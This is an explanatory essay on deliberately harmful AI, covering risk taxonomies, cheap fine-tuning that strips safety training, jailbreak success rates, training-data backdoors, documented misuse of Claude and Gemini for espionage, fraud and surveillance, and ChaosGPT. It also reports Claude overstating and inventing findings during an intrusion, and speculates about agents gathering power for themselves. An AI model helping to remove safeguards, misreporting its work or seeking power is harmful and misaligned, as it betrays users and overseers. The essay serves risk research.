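# Deliberately Harmful AI in Risk Assessment and Research Publication

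## What does it mean to build harmful AI on purpose?

Deliberately harmful AI is artificial intelligence that someone builds, retrains or sabotages so that it will do harm. Most work on AI safety concerns a different problem, systems that turn out dangerous although their developers wanted them safe. Both can lead to the same event. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match highly skilled people at most mental work. It describes an AI agent that runs a power grid and has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance. The agent overloads the line and burns it out, and the power fails. If the developers had trained the agent to cause a blackout, the same damage would be deliberate.

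Intentional and unintentional harm need different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to greatly reduce the danger when nobody intends harm. But a developer who wants to cause a blackout also tests the system, and those tests make the blackout more certain. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling (working out what an opponent might do) is a different discipline from quality assurance.

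Deliberate construction means building, retraining or sabotaging an AI system so that it does harm. Two related categories are accidents and misuse. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, including cases where a system pursues goals its developers did not want. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, whoever built it.

### Weights, safeguards and uplift

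A current AI model is a large network of simple processing nodes. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node acts on the next. A training procedure adjusts these numbers automatically over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, says the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images.

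Developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as input and output filters that run on the developer's computers and staff who watch accounts for abuse. A company that keeps its weights private controls both kinds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and switch the filters off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models after releasing them.

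Whether this makes a malicious person more dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much better they do at a harmful task with AI than with other available means. A model that repeats information already available in a good library gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

### Two ways of dividing the danger

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made an early attempt to classify malice alongside other sources of danger from AI. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight categories, based on how they became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment.

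| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyber weapon; a tester sabotages the software | An intruder turns a safe system against its purpose; a user orders it to do harm |
| By mistake | Developers give the system goals that clash with human values | The system misreads a command |
| Environment | People run a complete program of unknown origin, such as one extracted from a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
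| Independently | A self-improving system acquires goals of its own as it grows | A system more capable than people discards the rules they gave it |

Yampolskiy held that the top row is the worst because a designer who wants a dangerous system can also give it every other kind of flaw. He used this point against sceptics who regard AI's dangers as side effects of particular designs. Although a malicious designer could add all these flaws, most would not want to, because they need the system to be reliable. A thief needs a tool that obeys him, and a weapon that acquires its own goals is a poor weapon. Only someone who wants destruction for its own sake has no use for reliability.

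The row also covers more than it seems to, including both the engineer who builds a cyber weapon and the customer who gives an ordinary system a malicious order. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started from this classification in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, but revised it to classify separately who caused the harm (a human or an AI), whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, and when it arose. The separation helps because the old rows mix why a harm occurred ("on purpose") with who caused it ("independently"). An AI that deceives its operators to get its way, for example, does so independently and, in a fair sense, on purpose.

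Shah and colleagues classify risks differently, by which party has bad intent. In misuse, a user makes the system cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause and the developer did not intend, as could happen on a power grid. Structural risks come from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes a similar distinction between misalignment and mistakes: a model misbehaves when it pursues goals contrary to its developer's intentions, whereas a bug involves no such pursuit.

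Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all defined by reference to the developer's intent. None of them covers a developer who wants the harm, because nobody has defied him, his system does what he hoped, and he foresaw the result. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and the gap is reasonable for their purpose, since they group risks by what a developer can do about them and a malicious developer will do nothing. The gap matters much more in a general account of the danger. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) has a similar gap, since it divides harm from AI agents by whether the operator is benign or malicious and leaves out what the agent's builder wanted.

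*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems held by Mozilla and Columbia University, considers both the builder and the user. It compares a system that its builder designed and tuned for harm to a weapon, which is likely to do damage in any setting. It compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a user can do harm with deliberately or by accident.

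### Four routes and what they cost

Talk of "malicious AI" commonly runs together four activities that make very different demands on the person who attempts them.

The cheapest way to use AI for harm is to ask an existing model for help, which takes an account and very little money. Getting past a refusal takes skill, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Asking doesn't change the model's weights, so this is misuse rather than deliberate construction. Much of the recorded misuse is cruder, and Shah and colleagues found that most publicly known cases involved manipulated information, such as deepfakes and impersonation in scam calls.

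Altering an existing model takes more effort but hardly more money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a test in which researchers compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model whose weights are private, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Both models are now several generations old, and neither figure includes wages for the skilled people who did the work, but computing cost was not a barrier in either case.

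This route requires downloaded weights, a fine-tuning service or stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the best private ones, so a thief may not think stealing weights is worth the effort.

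The money spent in these experiments paid for making models willing to comply with harmful requests. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model, and a person still has to put it to harmful use. Someone who removes refusals because they find them annoying does not intend harm, so they are not deliberately building harmful AI, even though a criminal may later download the model. Someone who retrains a model to mislead the people who trust it is doing so deliberately.

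The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, specialised labour and computing for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one except states and large companies could train a harmful model of that kind from scratch. A program built for one narrow crime costs far less. The report also describes a cheaper way to get capability, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it can help a developer catch up with the leading systems but not overtake them. The advantage of training from scratch over altering an existing model is that there are no safeguards to remove and no supplier who might notice.

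An insider who sabotages an AI system needs access to it but not the money to train it, since the victim pays for that. Yampolskiy thought a programmer, a tester or "even janitor" might have such access. The skill required depends on whether the saboteur alters the software or the data from which the model learns. Altering the data may take little skill. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it, and that defending against this takes far more work than doing it. Since developers gather much of their training text from the internet, a person who plants documents there may get the same result without inside access.

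In the DeepMind scheme, Shah and colleagues count modifying a model against its developer's wishes as misuse, which covers the person who alters one. But a model that an insider has corrupted would probably fall under misalignment, because it does harm for reasons that lie in its training and that its designers would not endorse. The investigator who finds it would still have to work out that a colleague was responsible.

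### Who would want to

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) call AI that is deliberately built to be harmful "malevolent AI" and list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to build it. Grouping these actors by motive is more useful than grouping them by type, as they do, because motive affects what each actor would settle for.

The largest group wants an advantage over others. Militaries seek dominance through cyber weapons and robot soldiers, governments want to control their people or bring down other governments, corporations would break the law to destroy competitors, and "villains" want to take over the world. Pistono and Yampolskiy stress that wanting to subjugate one group, or to get ahead of it, is motive enough; none of these actors needs to hate humanity. Profit drives criminals, who would like an AI to commit the offence and take the blame, and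 malicious hackers who steal information or money. Other hackers want to wreck infrastructure, so they belong with the actors who want destruction, as do doomsday cults and suicidal people who would use AI to end their own lives.

The remaining groups on the list want to demonstrate something. Psychopaths, in the list's wording, want their names in the history books. People who deny that AI is risky might abandon caution to prove their point. Unethical safety researchers might build a dangerous system to justify their funding. The deniers do not belong on the list, because they expect no harm and any harm they cause is an accident. *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy's version of the argument for general readers in The Conversation, all but concedes this by describing them as "making errors". It omits the villains and the suicidal, leaving nine entries.

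Pistono and Yampolskiy call their list far from comprehensive, but its weakness is that it shows only which motives are conceivable. They write that what matters is how many such builders there would be and how often they would try, but they estimate neither. Cost separates the actors on the list to some extent. Nearly all of those who could pay to build a leading model from scratch are seeking advantage, and most of them want to survive their own success. Cults and lone attackers would have to alter an existing system. Pistono and Yampolskiy warned that wide distribution of open-source AI might let people without much technical sophistication convert a safe product into a malevolent one. They also thought that more people would look for flaws to fix than for flaws to exploit, but they did not decide which effect would be greater.

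### Two hard cases

A military drone that kills the soldiers it was ordered to kill has worked as intended. Its builders meant it to do harm, so it literally fits the definition of deliberate construction, and Slattery and colleagues classify lethal autonomous weapons under malicious actors and misuse. Many people would still refuse to call the engineers malicious, especially if their country was defending itself. Yampolskiy thought that little could prevent malevolent AI until the law made its creation a crime. Such a law would have to distinguish malevolent AI from "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system", and he called drawing that distinction an important problem but did not solve it.

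His own table is inconsistent here. Among the mistakes in design, he lists an AI that Islamic State builds, correctly, to enforce Sharia law and an AI that the West builds, correctly, to enforce liberal democracy, because each side may consider the other's system malevolent. But neither builder has made a mistake. The problem is that calling an AI "malevolent" also judges its builder. Asking only whether the builder intended harm avoids that judgment. The drone then counts as harmful AI built on purpose, and whether the killing was justified is a separate question for law and ethics. However, anyone who estimates how many builders of harmful AI there are must then say whether the count includes defence ministries. If a drone kills civilians because it mistook them for soldiers, that is still an accident, even though its makers built it to kill.

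A safety researcher may train a harmful model in order to study it, without intending any harm, and there are good reasons to do so. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The direct way to find out is to carry out the fine-tuning. Help Net Security describes a model that, after training to give insecure coding advice, also produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas, a finding that required someone to train a model to behave badly.

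This researcher intends the model to misbehave in the laboratory but intends no harm outside it, so her work is not deliberate construction. The unethical colleague on the 2016 list is a closer call than the list suggests, because he wants alarm and money and may hope that nobody gets hurt. His work becomes deliberate construction once harm is part of the plan. But the two could have identical model weights, and a thief who copied either set could do the same things with it. François and colleagues note that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may change over time. A builder's intent is no easier to discern, so an outsider has to judge by conduct, chiefly by whether the researcher kept the model where nobody else could run it.

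## What have malicious actors done with AI, and what do tests show they could do?

Nearly all the harm on public record has come from misuse, the easiest of the four routes, in which someone asks a finished model for help. The companies that run these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published most of the evidence. They can see what customers ask of their own services, so the public knows far more about misuse than about altered models, models built for harm, or sabotage.

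### Misuse of finished models

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one stage of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

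Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so someone had to check the results. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the labour, not its uplift, which is how much it added to what the operators could do without it. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations unaided. Claude most likely helped by letting a small staff attack more targets at once.

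Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers many operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The report also describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In a separate theft, AI agents did nearly all the work as the criminals broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers.

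Anthropic thinks attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its cases only partly support this, since the Russian group looks like a professional service that would have been dangerous anyway. The criminals are better evidence, because Anthropic judges that campaigns like theirs would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Still, nobody can observe what the same criminals would have managed without Claude.

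*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to prepare attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after breaking in, the kind of work that GTG-1002 delegated to it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score well above zero without any victims. They chose addition to catch attacks early, and they say that the scores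 do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The increase therefore reflects how worrying the activity looked, and the number of people harmed could have followed a different trend.

Google's best-known case has the same difficulty. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's maker knows about it. Google believed this was the first time it had caught an attacker using a zero-day exploit developed with AI's help. Criminals were planning to use it on many victims at once. Google inferred that AI was involved from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, but did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid login. Google alerted the software's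 maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit, so it may never have hurt anyone.

Fraud requires much less capability from a model, and its victims are easier to count. Anthropic found that an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as most of the people. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters held conversations with at least 25,000 real users, who paid to keep talking. The studio hired a smaller number of real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single one revealed the fraud.

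OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had stopped and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI found that these groups mostly added AI to their existing ways of working. For example, a Cambodian scam network wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are again mainly scams and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that influence operators who used Gemini for articles, images and code had not gained a breakthrough from it.

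In the case with the widest reach, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on the owner of a phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not shut down the finished platform, which runs on models inside Mali.

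Anthropic also found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

The biological cases attracted the most press attention and are the hardest to classify. Anthropic describes five projects in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons, but it does not assert that any of them intended harm. The same experiments might lead to a vaccine, though some of the scientists hid where they were or kept the details of their work vague. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research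 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one of the five cases, safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models had limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic thinks the help was mainly clerical. These cases are good evidence that researchers will evade controls to use American models, but not that anybody has tried to make a biological weapon with Claude.

Some specialists think the companies overstate the threat. *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that AI is "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". It argues that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, and that a new technology is seldom enough to make them change. This fits OpenAI's findings well. Most of the crimes in Anthropic's report are also old ones, but old crimes can do much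 more damage when a few people can commit them against 200 companies at a time.

### Models altered or built for harm

Since 2023 criminals have been selling one another chatbots supposedly without ethical restrictions. The first to become widely known went on sale in mid-2023. Its seller said he had further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model released in 2021, on material about malware. He closed the service within weeks, after it drew attention from journalists. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral.

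The fullest study of this market is *Malla*, which Lin, Cui and colleagues at Indiana University published in 2024. They examined 212 malicious services and identified eight underlying models, all of which already existed. Several belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the sellers sold access to them after finding a way around their refusals. Others were open-weight models that somebody had already retrained to refuse less.

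Customers of criminal chatbots were usually paying extra for a model they could have accessed themselves. Reselling access to someone else's model is misuse, but the first seller built harmful AI on purpose if he told the truth about the extra training. The market as a whole provides little evidence about whether criminals can create capable models, because hardly any of them needed to try.

In a stronger example of deliberate construction from Anthropic's misuse cases, a small team of freelancers, probably in Russia, set out to build a swarm of attack drones. They trained an image-recognition model on footage of fighting in Ukraine to tell "enemy" equipment from "friendly". They designed the drones so that a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code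 onto real circuit boards. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to them.

These freelancers did not have to pay to train a leading model from scratch, because small models can recognise a vehicle and steer a drone towards it. Claude did much of their programming, although its developer forbids such work. The builders of the surveillance platform in Mali also used a model with safeguards for engineering work, and neither system had safeguards of its own.

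Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, could in principle give a malicious builder more general abilities. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised campaigns by seven laboratories in China to distil its Claude models, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has its own reasons to object. Nothing in its account suggests that the laboratories wanted harmful models. The safety concern is that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and that the copy can gain dangerous abilities even when the harvested answers contain little about dangerous subjects. If the laboratory then publishes the copy's weights, anyone can download them.

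There is less evidence of sabotage. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals have begun to compromise AI software and the components it depends on, apparently to get into victims' networks, where they could deploy ransomware or demand money. These attacks don't change how the model itself behaves. Most public knowledge about corrupting a model through its training data comes from researchers' experiments.

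### An AI told to destroy humanity

Almost everyone who has used AI maliciously so far wanted money, secrets or a military advantage. The famous example of an AI with a purely destructive goal is ChaosGPT, which an anonymous person set running in April 2023. The person took a freely available program that let an OpenAI model plan and carry out a series of tasks, gave it goals that included destroying humanity and dominating the world, and posted videos of what happened. Nobody was hurt. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most powerful bomb ever built and made notes on it. It tried to recruit a second AI agent, which declined. It also posted threats on Twitter, where it gained some followers before the site suspended the account.

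ChaosGPT was a stunt, and the person behind it probably expected it to fail. It is weak evidence both that malicious AI is a real danger and that the danger is laughable, though people have cited it as proof of each. It does show that at least one person will give an AI such a goal for amusement, at almost no cost, and that a model from early 2023 could do nothing with the goal. Two and a half years later, Claude was carrying on GTG-1002's intrusions across sessions that lasted several days, so ChaosGPT's failure doesn't indicate what a current model would do with the same instructions.

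A successful major terrorist attack that uses AI is still hypothetical. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, studies how developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and its title implies that the first one has not happened yet.

### What the companies cannot see

A second RUSI commentary, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that most documented criminal activity has used closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Documented cases are a poor guide to how much misuse involves open-weight models. If half of all misuse took place on downloaded models running on private computers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would see none of that half, and nearly all the published cases would still involve closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are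 more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about the biological cases, which came to light partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

There is better evidence that malicious users prefer closed models, at least for now. Many of the people in Anthropic's report bought access through resellers, opened accounts under false names or disguised their location to reach Claude. They would hardly have bothered if a free download had worked as well. Cost may matter too. RUSI estimates that renting the hardware for one leading open-weight model, released in July 2026, costs between £31,000 and £34,000 a month, which would deter a petty criminal but not an intelligence service.

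The preference may not last, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models, so customers don't need their own hardware to run them. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five such companies and found no mention of a compulsory filter on every request and answer. Some users already move between models. The developer behind one of the biological cases wrote software that sent requests to a more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. In such cases, each company sees only the part of the operation that used its own model and may mistake that for the whole operation.

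Evidence about the misuse of closed models has gaps too. A company finds the users its detectors flag, and Anthropic notes that people who openly state a malicious purpose tend to be less sophisticated, so careful users are more likely to be missing from its report. Anthropic also publishes the most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. Missing users make misuse look rarer than it is, while selecting notable cases makes the average case look more serious than it is. Guru and colleagues could use only accounts about which they had enough detail.

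A company also doesn't usually learn how things turned out. It can read engineers' requests about a rocket, for example, but it can't see whether the rocket worked. Case reports can therefore show that certain things have happened, but they are poor evidence of how often. Dividing the number of cases by the number of users would not give a reliable rate.

### What the tests measured

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running tests, such as sending harmful requests to models and scoring the answers. *Guardrails Under Test* presents the pilot run of a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet. The testers asked AI models to help malicious actors prepare for terrorism, and judged that almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift despite the models' safeguards.

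That figure measures what models will provide. It is a bad result for the companies, since a model that refused reliably would score close to zero. However, the one-in-three rate does not mean that a third of terrorists would get help. The rate depends on which requests and models the testers chose, and a real user can ask again after a refusal. Scoring answers also cannot establish uplift, because the person might have found the same answer elsewhere or might fail at the practical work. The figure does not show how long refusals last once someone tries to remove them.

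*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial that measured uplift directly. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and AI models. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed the whole process.

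In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent finished (four people), compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) in the group without. This is only weak evidence that AI did not help, because a trial this small would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing.

The separate tasks are more informative, since many more people completed at least one of them. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five, although no single difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from about 0.7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to about 2.6, a large benefit. They also found signs that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the trial does not rule out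 the possibility that there was none.

This trial is much better evidence about uplift than any benchmark of answers, and it points to a real gap between knowing what to do and being physically able to do it. Its main limits are who took part and when. The participants were novices working over a single summer, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or groups that work together for years. They also used the models of mid-2025. Anthropic says that its models from that year were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. The trial is best read as a measurement of one generation of models, and somebody should repeat it with the next.

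### Intent, money and success

The case people most often use to think about determined, well-funded killers is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that predates all of these models. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to want mass death. The cult had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and enough money to build its own chemical plant. Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

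The cult's biological programme failed. Its members released what they believed to be deadly material several times in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows it made nobody seriously ill. The chemical programme succeeded, though never on the scale Asahara wanted. Its nerve gas killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. The cult rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and Danzig and colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the attacks suggested.

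It is reassuring that a cult with more money and freedom than almost any terrorist could hope for spent about five years trying to develop biological weapons and failed. Much of what it lacked was practical skill that people learn by working beside someone who already has it, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the chatbots of 2025 were only a modest substitute for that. The cult's leaders also gave important jobs to loyal followers instead of the people best suited to them. AI would not have changed that, although competent AI advice might have reduced the harm it did to the program.

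Aum did kill people, however, after a long series of failures and accidents. Danzig and colleagues put great weight on that persistence. A group that keeps trying can gain a good deal from a model that explains why its last attempt failed, even if the model can't make a first attempt succeed. The Yemeni engineers asked Claude for such an explanation within hours of their failed launch.

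## Do malicious builders refute the view that good engineering will keep AI safe?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay in the 2019 AI collection *Possible Minds*, that the AI catastrophes people imagine would require engineers to behave absurdly. In one of his examples, a machine ordered to keep the water behind a dam at a fixed level floods a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because, he says, they assume that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would misunderstand a simple instruction. He thinks balancing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include them.

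His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harms that people fear from AI are design blunders.
2. Anyone able to build a powerful AI is a competent engineer, and competent engineers test what they build and correct its faults.
3. So the feared harms will not occur.

The history of accidents partly supports the second premise. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and better designs. He sees no reason engineers would drop those habits when they build AI.

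Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument using aviation. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he said it would have been stupid to send a thousand people across the ocean in the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. Almost anyone can imagine ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but it takes real talent to design a reliable one. He expects AI to become safe the same way, and proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it cannot produce anything that violates them.

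TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. This weakens the comparison with AI for anyone who fears a disaster that leaves no second attempt. Aviation also shows that good engineering does not prevent deliberate misuse, since the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001 were in good working order.

### "Don't build one"

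Pinker considers a malicious machine in only two sentences. He grants that people can imagine an evil "Doomsday Computer" that would be "universally empowered" and that nobody could switch off or tamper with, but his answer is "Don't build one."

Good engineering advice helps only those willing to follow it, and a person who wants to build a harmful machine will ignore it. Yampolskiy made this point in 2015, replying to earlier sceptics that their criticism does not apply to AI that is "dangerous by design". In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, he called malevolent AI the strongest argument against such scepticism. A sceptic can claim that engineers will prevent any particular accident, but in Yampolskiy's view it seems that nothing could be done about a person who designs a dangerous system on purpose.

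He also reports that some senior researchers contacted him and Pistono because they feared that the pair's 2016 paper on malevolent AI would hurt funding for AI research. He takes this as a sign of how powerful the argument is, but it is weak evidence, because a bad argument can frighten funders just as easily.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arrived at the same problem while trying to make AI safe. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. But he points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a villain has no reason to adopt a safe design. He calls this the "Dr. Evil" problem (*Interview with Stuart Russell*). LeCun's hard-wired objectives have the same limitation, because somebody has to decide to put them in.

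A malicious builder would probably keep the parts of the design that make the AI obey him and leave out the part that protects everyone else.

Malicious construction is a counterexample to the premise that every feared harm is a blunder. Testing doesn't prevent deliberate harm, since a malicious builder tests too. The sceptic's conclusion that good engineering will keep AI safe therefore doesn't follow, but that doesn't prove there is danger. To show that malicious builders will cause serious harm, one must also defend the claims that someone will want to build a harmful system, that they will be able to, and that nobody will stop them.

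### Will someone want to?

LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that it would be "really stupid" to give an AI the goal of dominating people, and that nobody would buy one. Few customers would pay for an AI that dominates them, but plenty might pay for one to dominate other people, and Mali's intelligence service already has a surveillance platform. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that an actor could sometimes gain by exploiting AI's security risks.

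Pinker's own argument gives a reason to worry about malicious builders. He holds that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", meaning that being smart is different from wanting something. People want to dominate one another because they evolved through competition, and a machine need not share that desire. LeCun makes the same point with orangutans, which are clever but live alone and have no urge to rule. Both men argue from this that an intelligent machine would not spontaneously seek power. But if a machine's goals do not come from its intelligence, its builder has to supply them and can choose bad ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a general form of the same idea, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yampolskiy cites it against people who expect a superintelligent machine to be kind.

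What a malicious builder wants still matters, because his AI may do harm he didn't intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey of the worst dangers from AI, describes a bad actor who gives AI agents ambitious goals and little supervision because they get more done without restrictions. It notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has speculated that someone like Vladimir Putin might do this. Such a person wants to win, but if his agents start to gather power for themselves, he loses along with everyone else. Although he intended harm, the worst of what follows is an accident that good engineering would have prevented.

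Someone will almost certainly want AI built for theft, spying or killing enemies, because people have already commissioned or attempted all of these. A leader who takes reckless risks in pursuit of power is also plausible. There is much less evidence that anyone capable wants to destroy everybody, and the person who gave ChaosGPT that goal was probably joking.

### Will they be able to?

Pinker argues that an AI that tried to seize power without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, supply its electricity and make its robots. A malicious builder weakens this argument, since the AI would have one willing helper from the start. One helper can't run a chip factory, but Yampolskiy points out that a system with internet access can hire more people and pay them in digital currency.

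Some of the evidence that reassured sceptics is now out of date. Pinker wrote in 2019 that AI worked only on well-defined problems that needed no step-by-step reasoning, which is not true of a model that can carry on a network intrusion for days. In 2024 LeCun told TIME that a RAND Corporation study showed existing models did not make it easier to plan a biological weapon, but he added that future systems were "a different story". Anthropic no longer gives the assurance about its current models that it gave about its 2025 models.

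Pinker's other argument has held up better. He says that knowledge of the physical world comes from testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster can't replace that testing. A malicious builder has to do the testing in secret. The engineers who made turbojets reliable had decades, many colleagues and a public record of crashes to learn from, and a hidden team has little of this. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists, for example, worked in secret for years without success.

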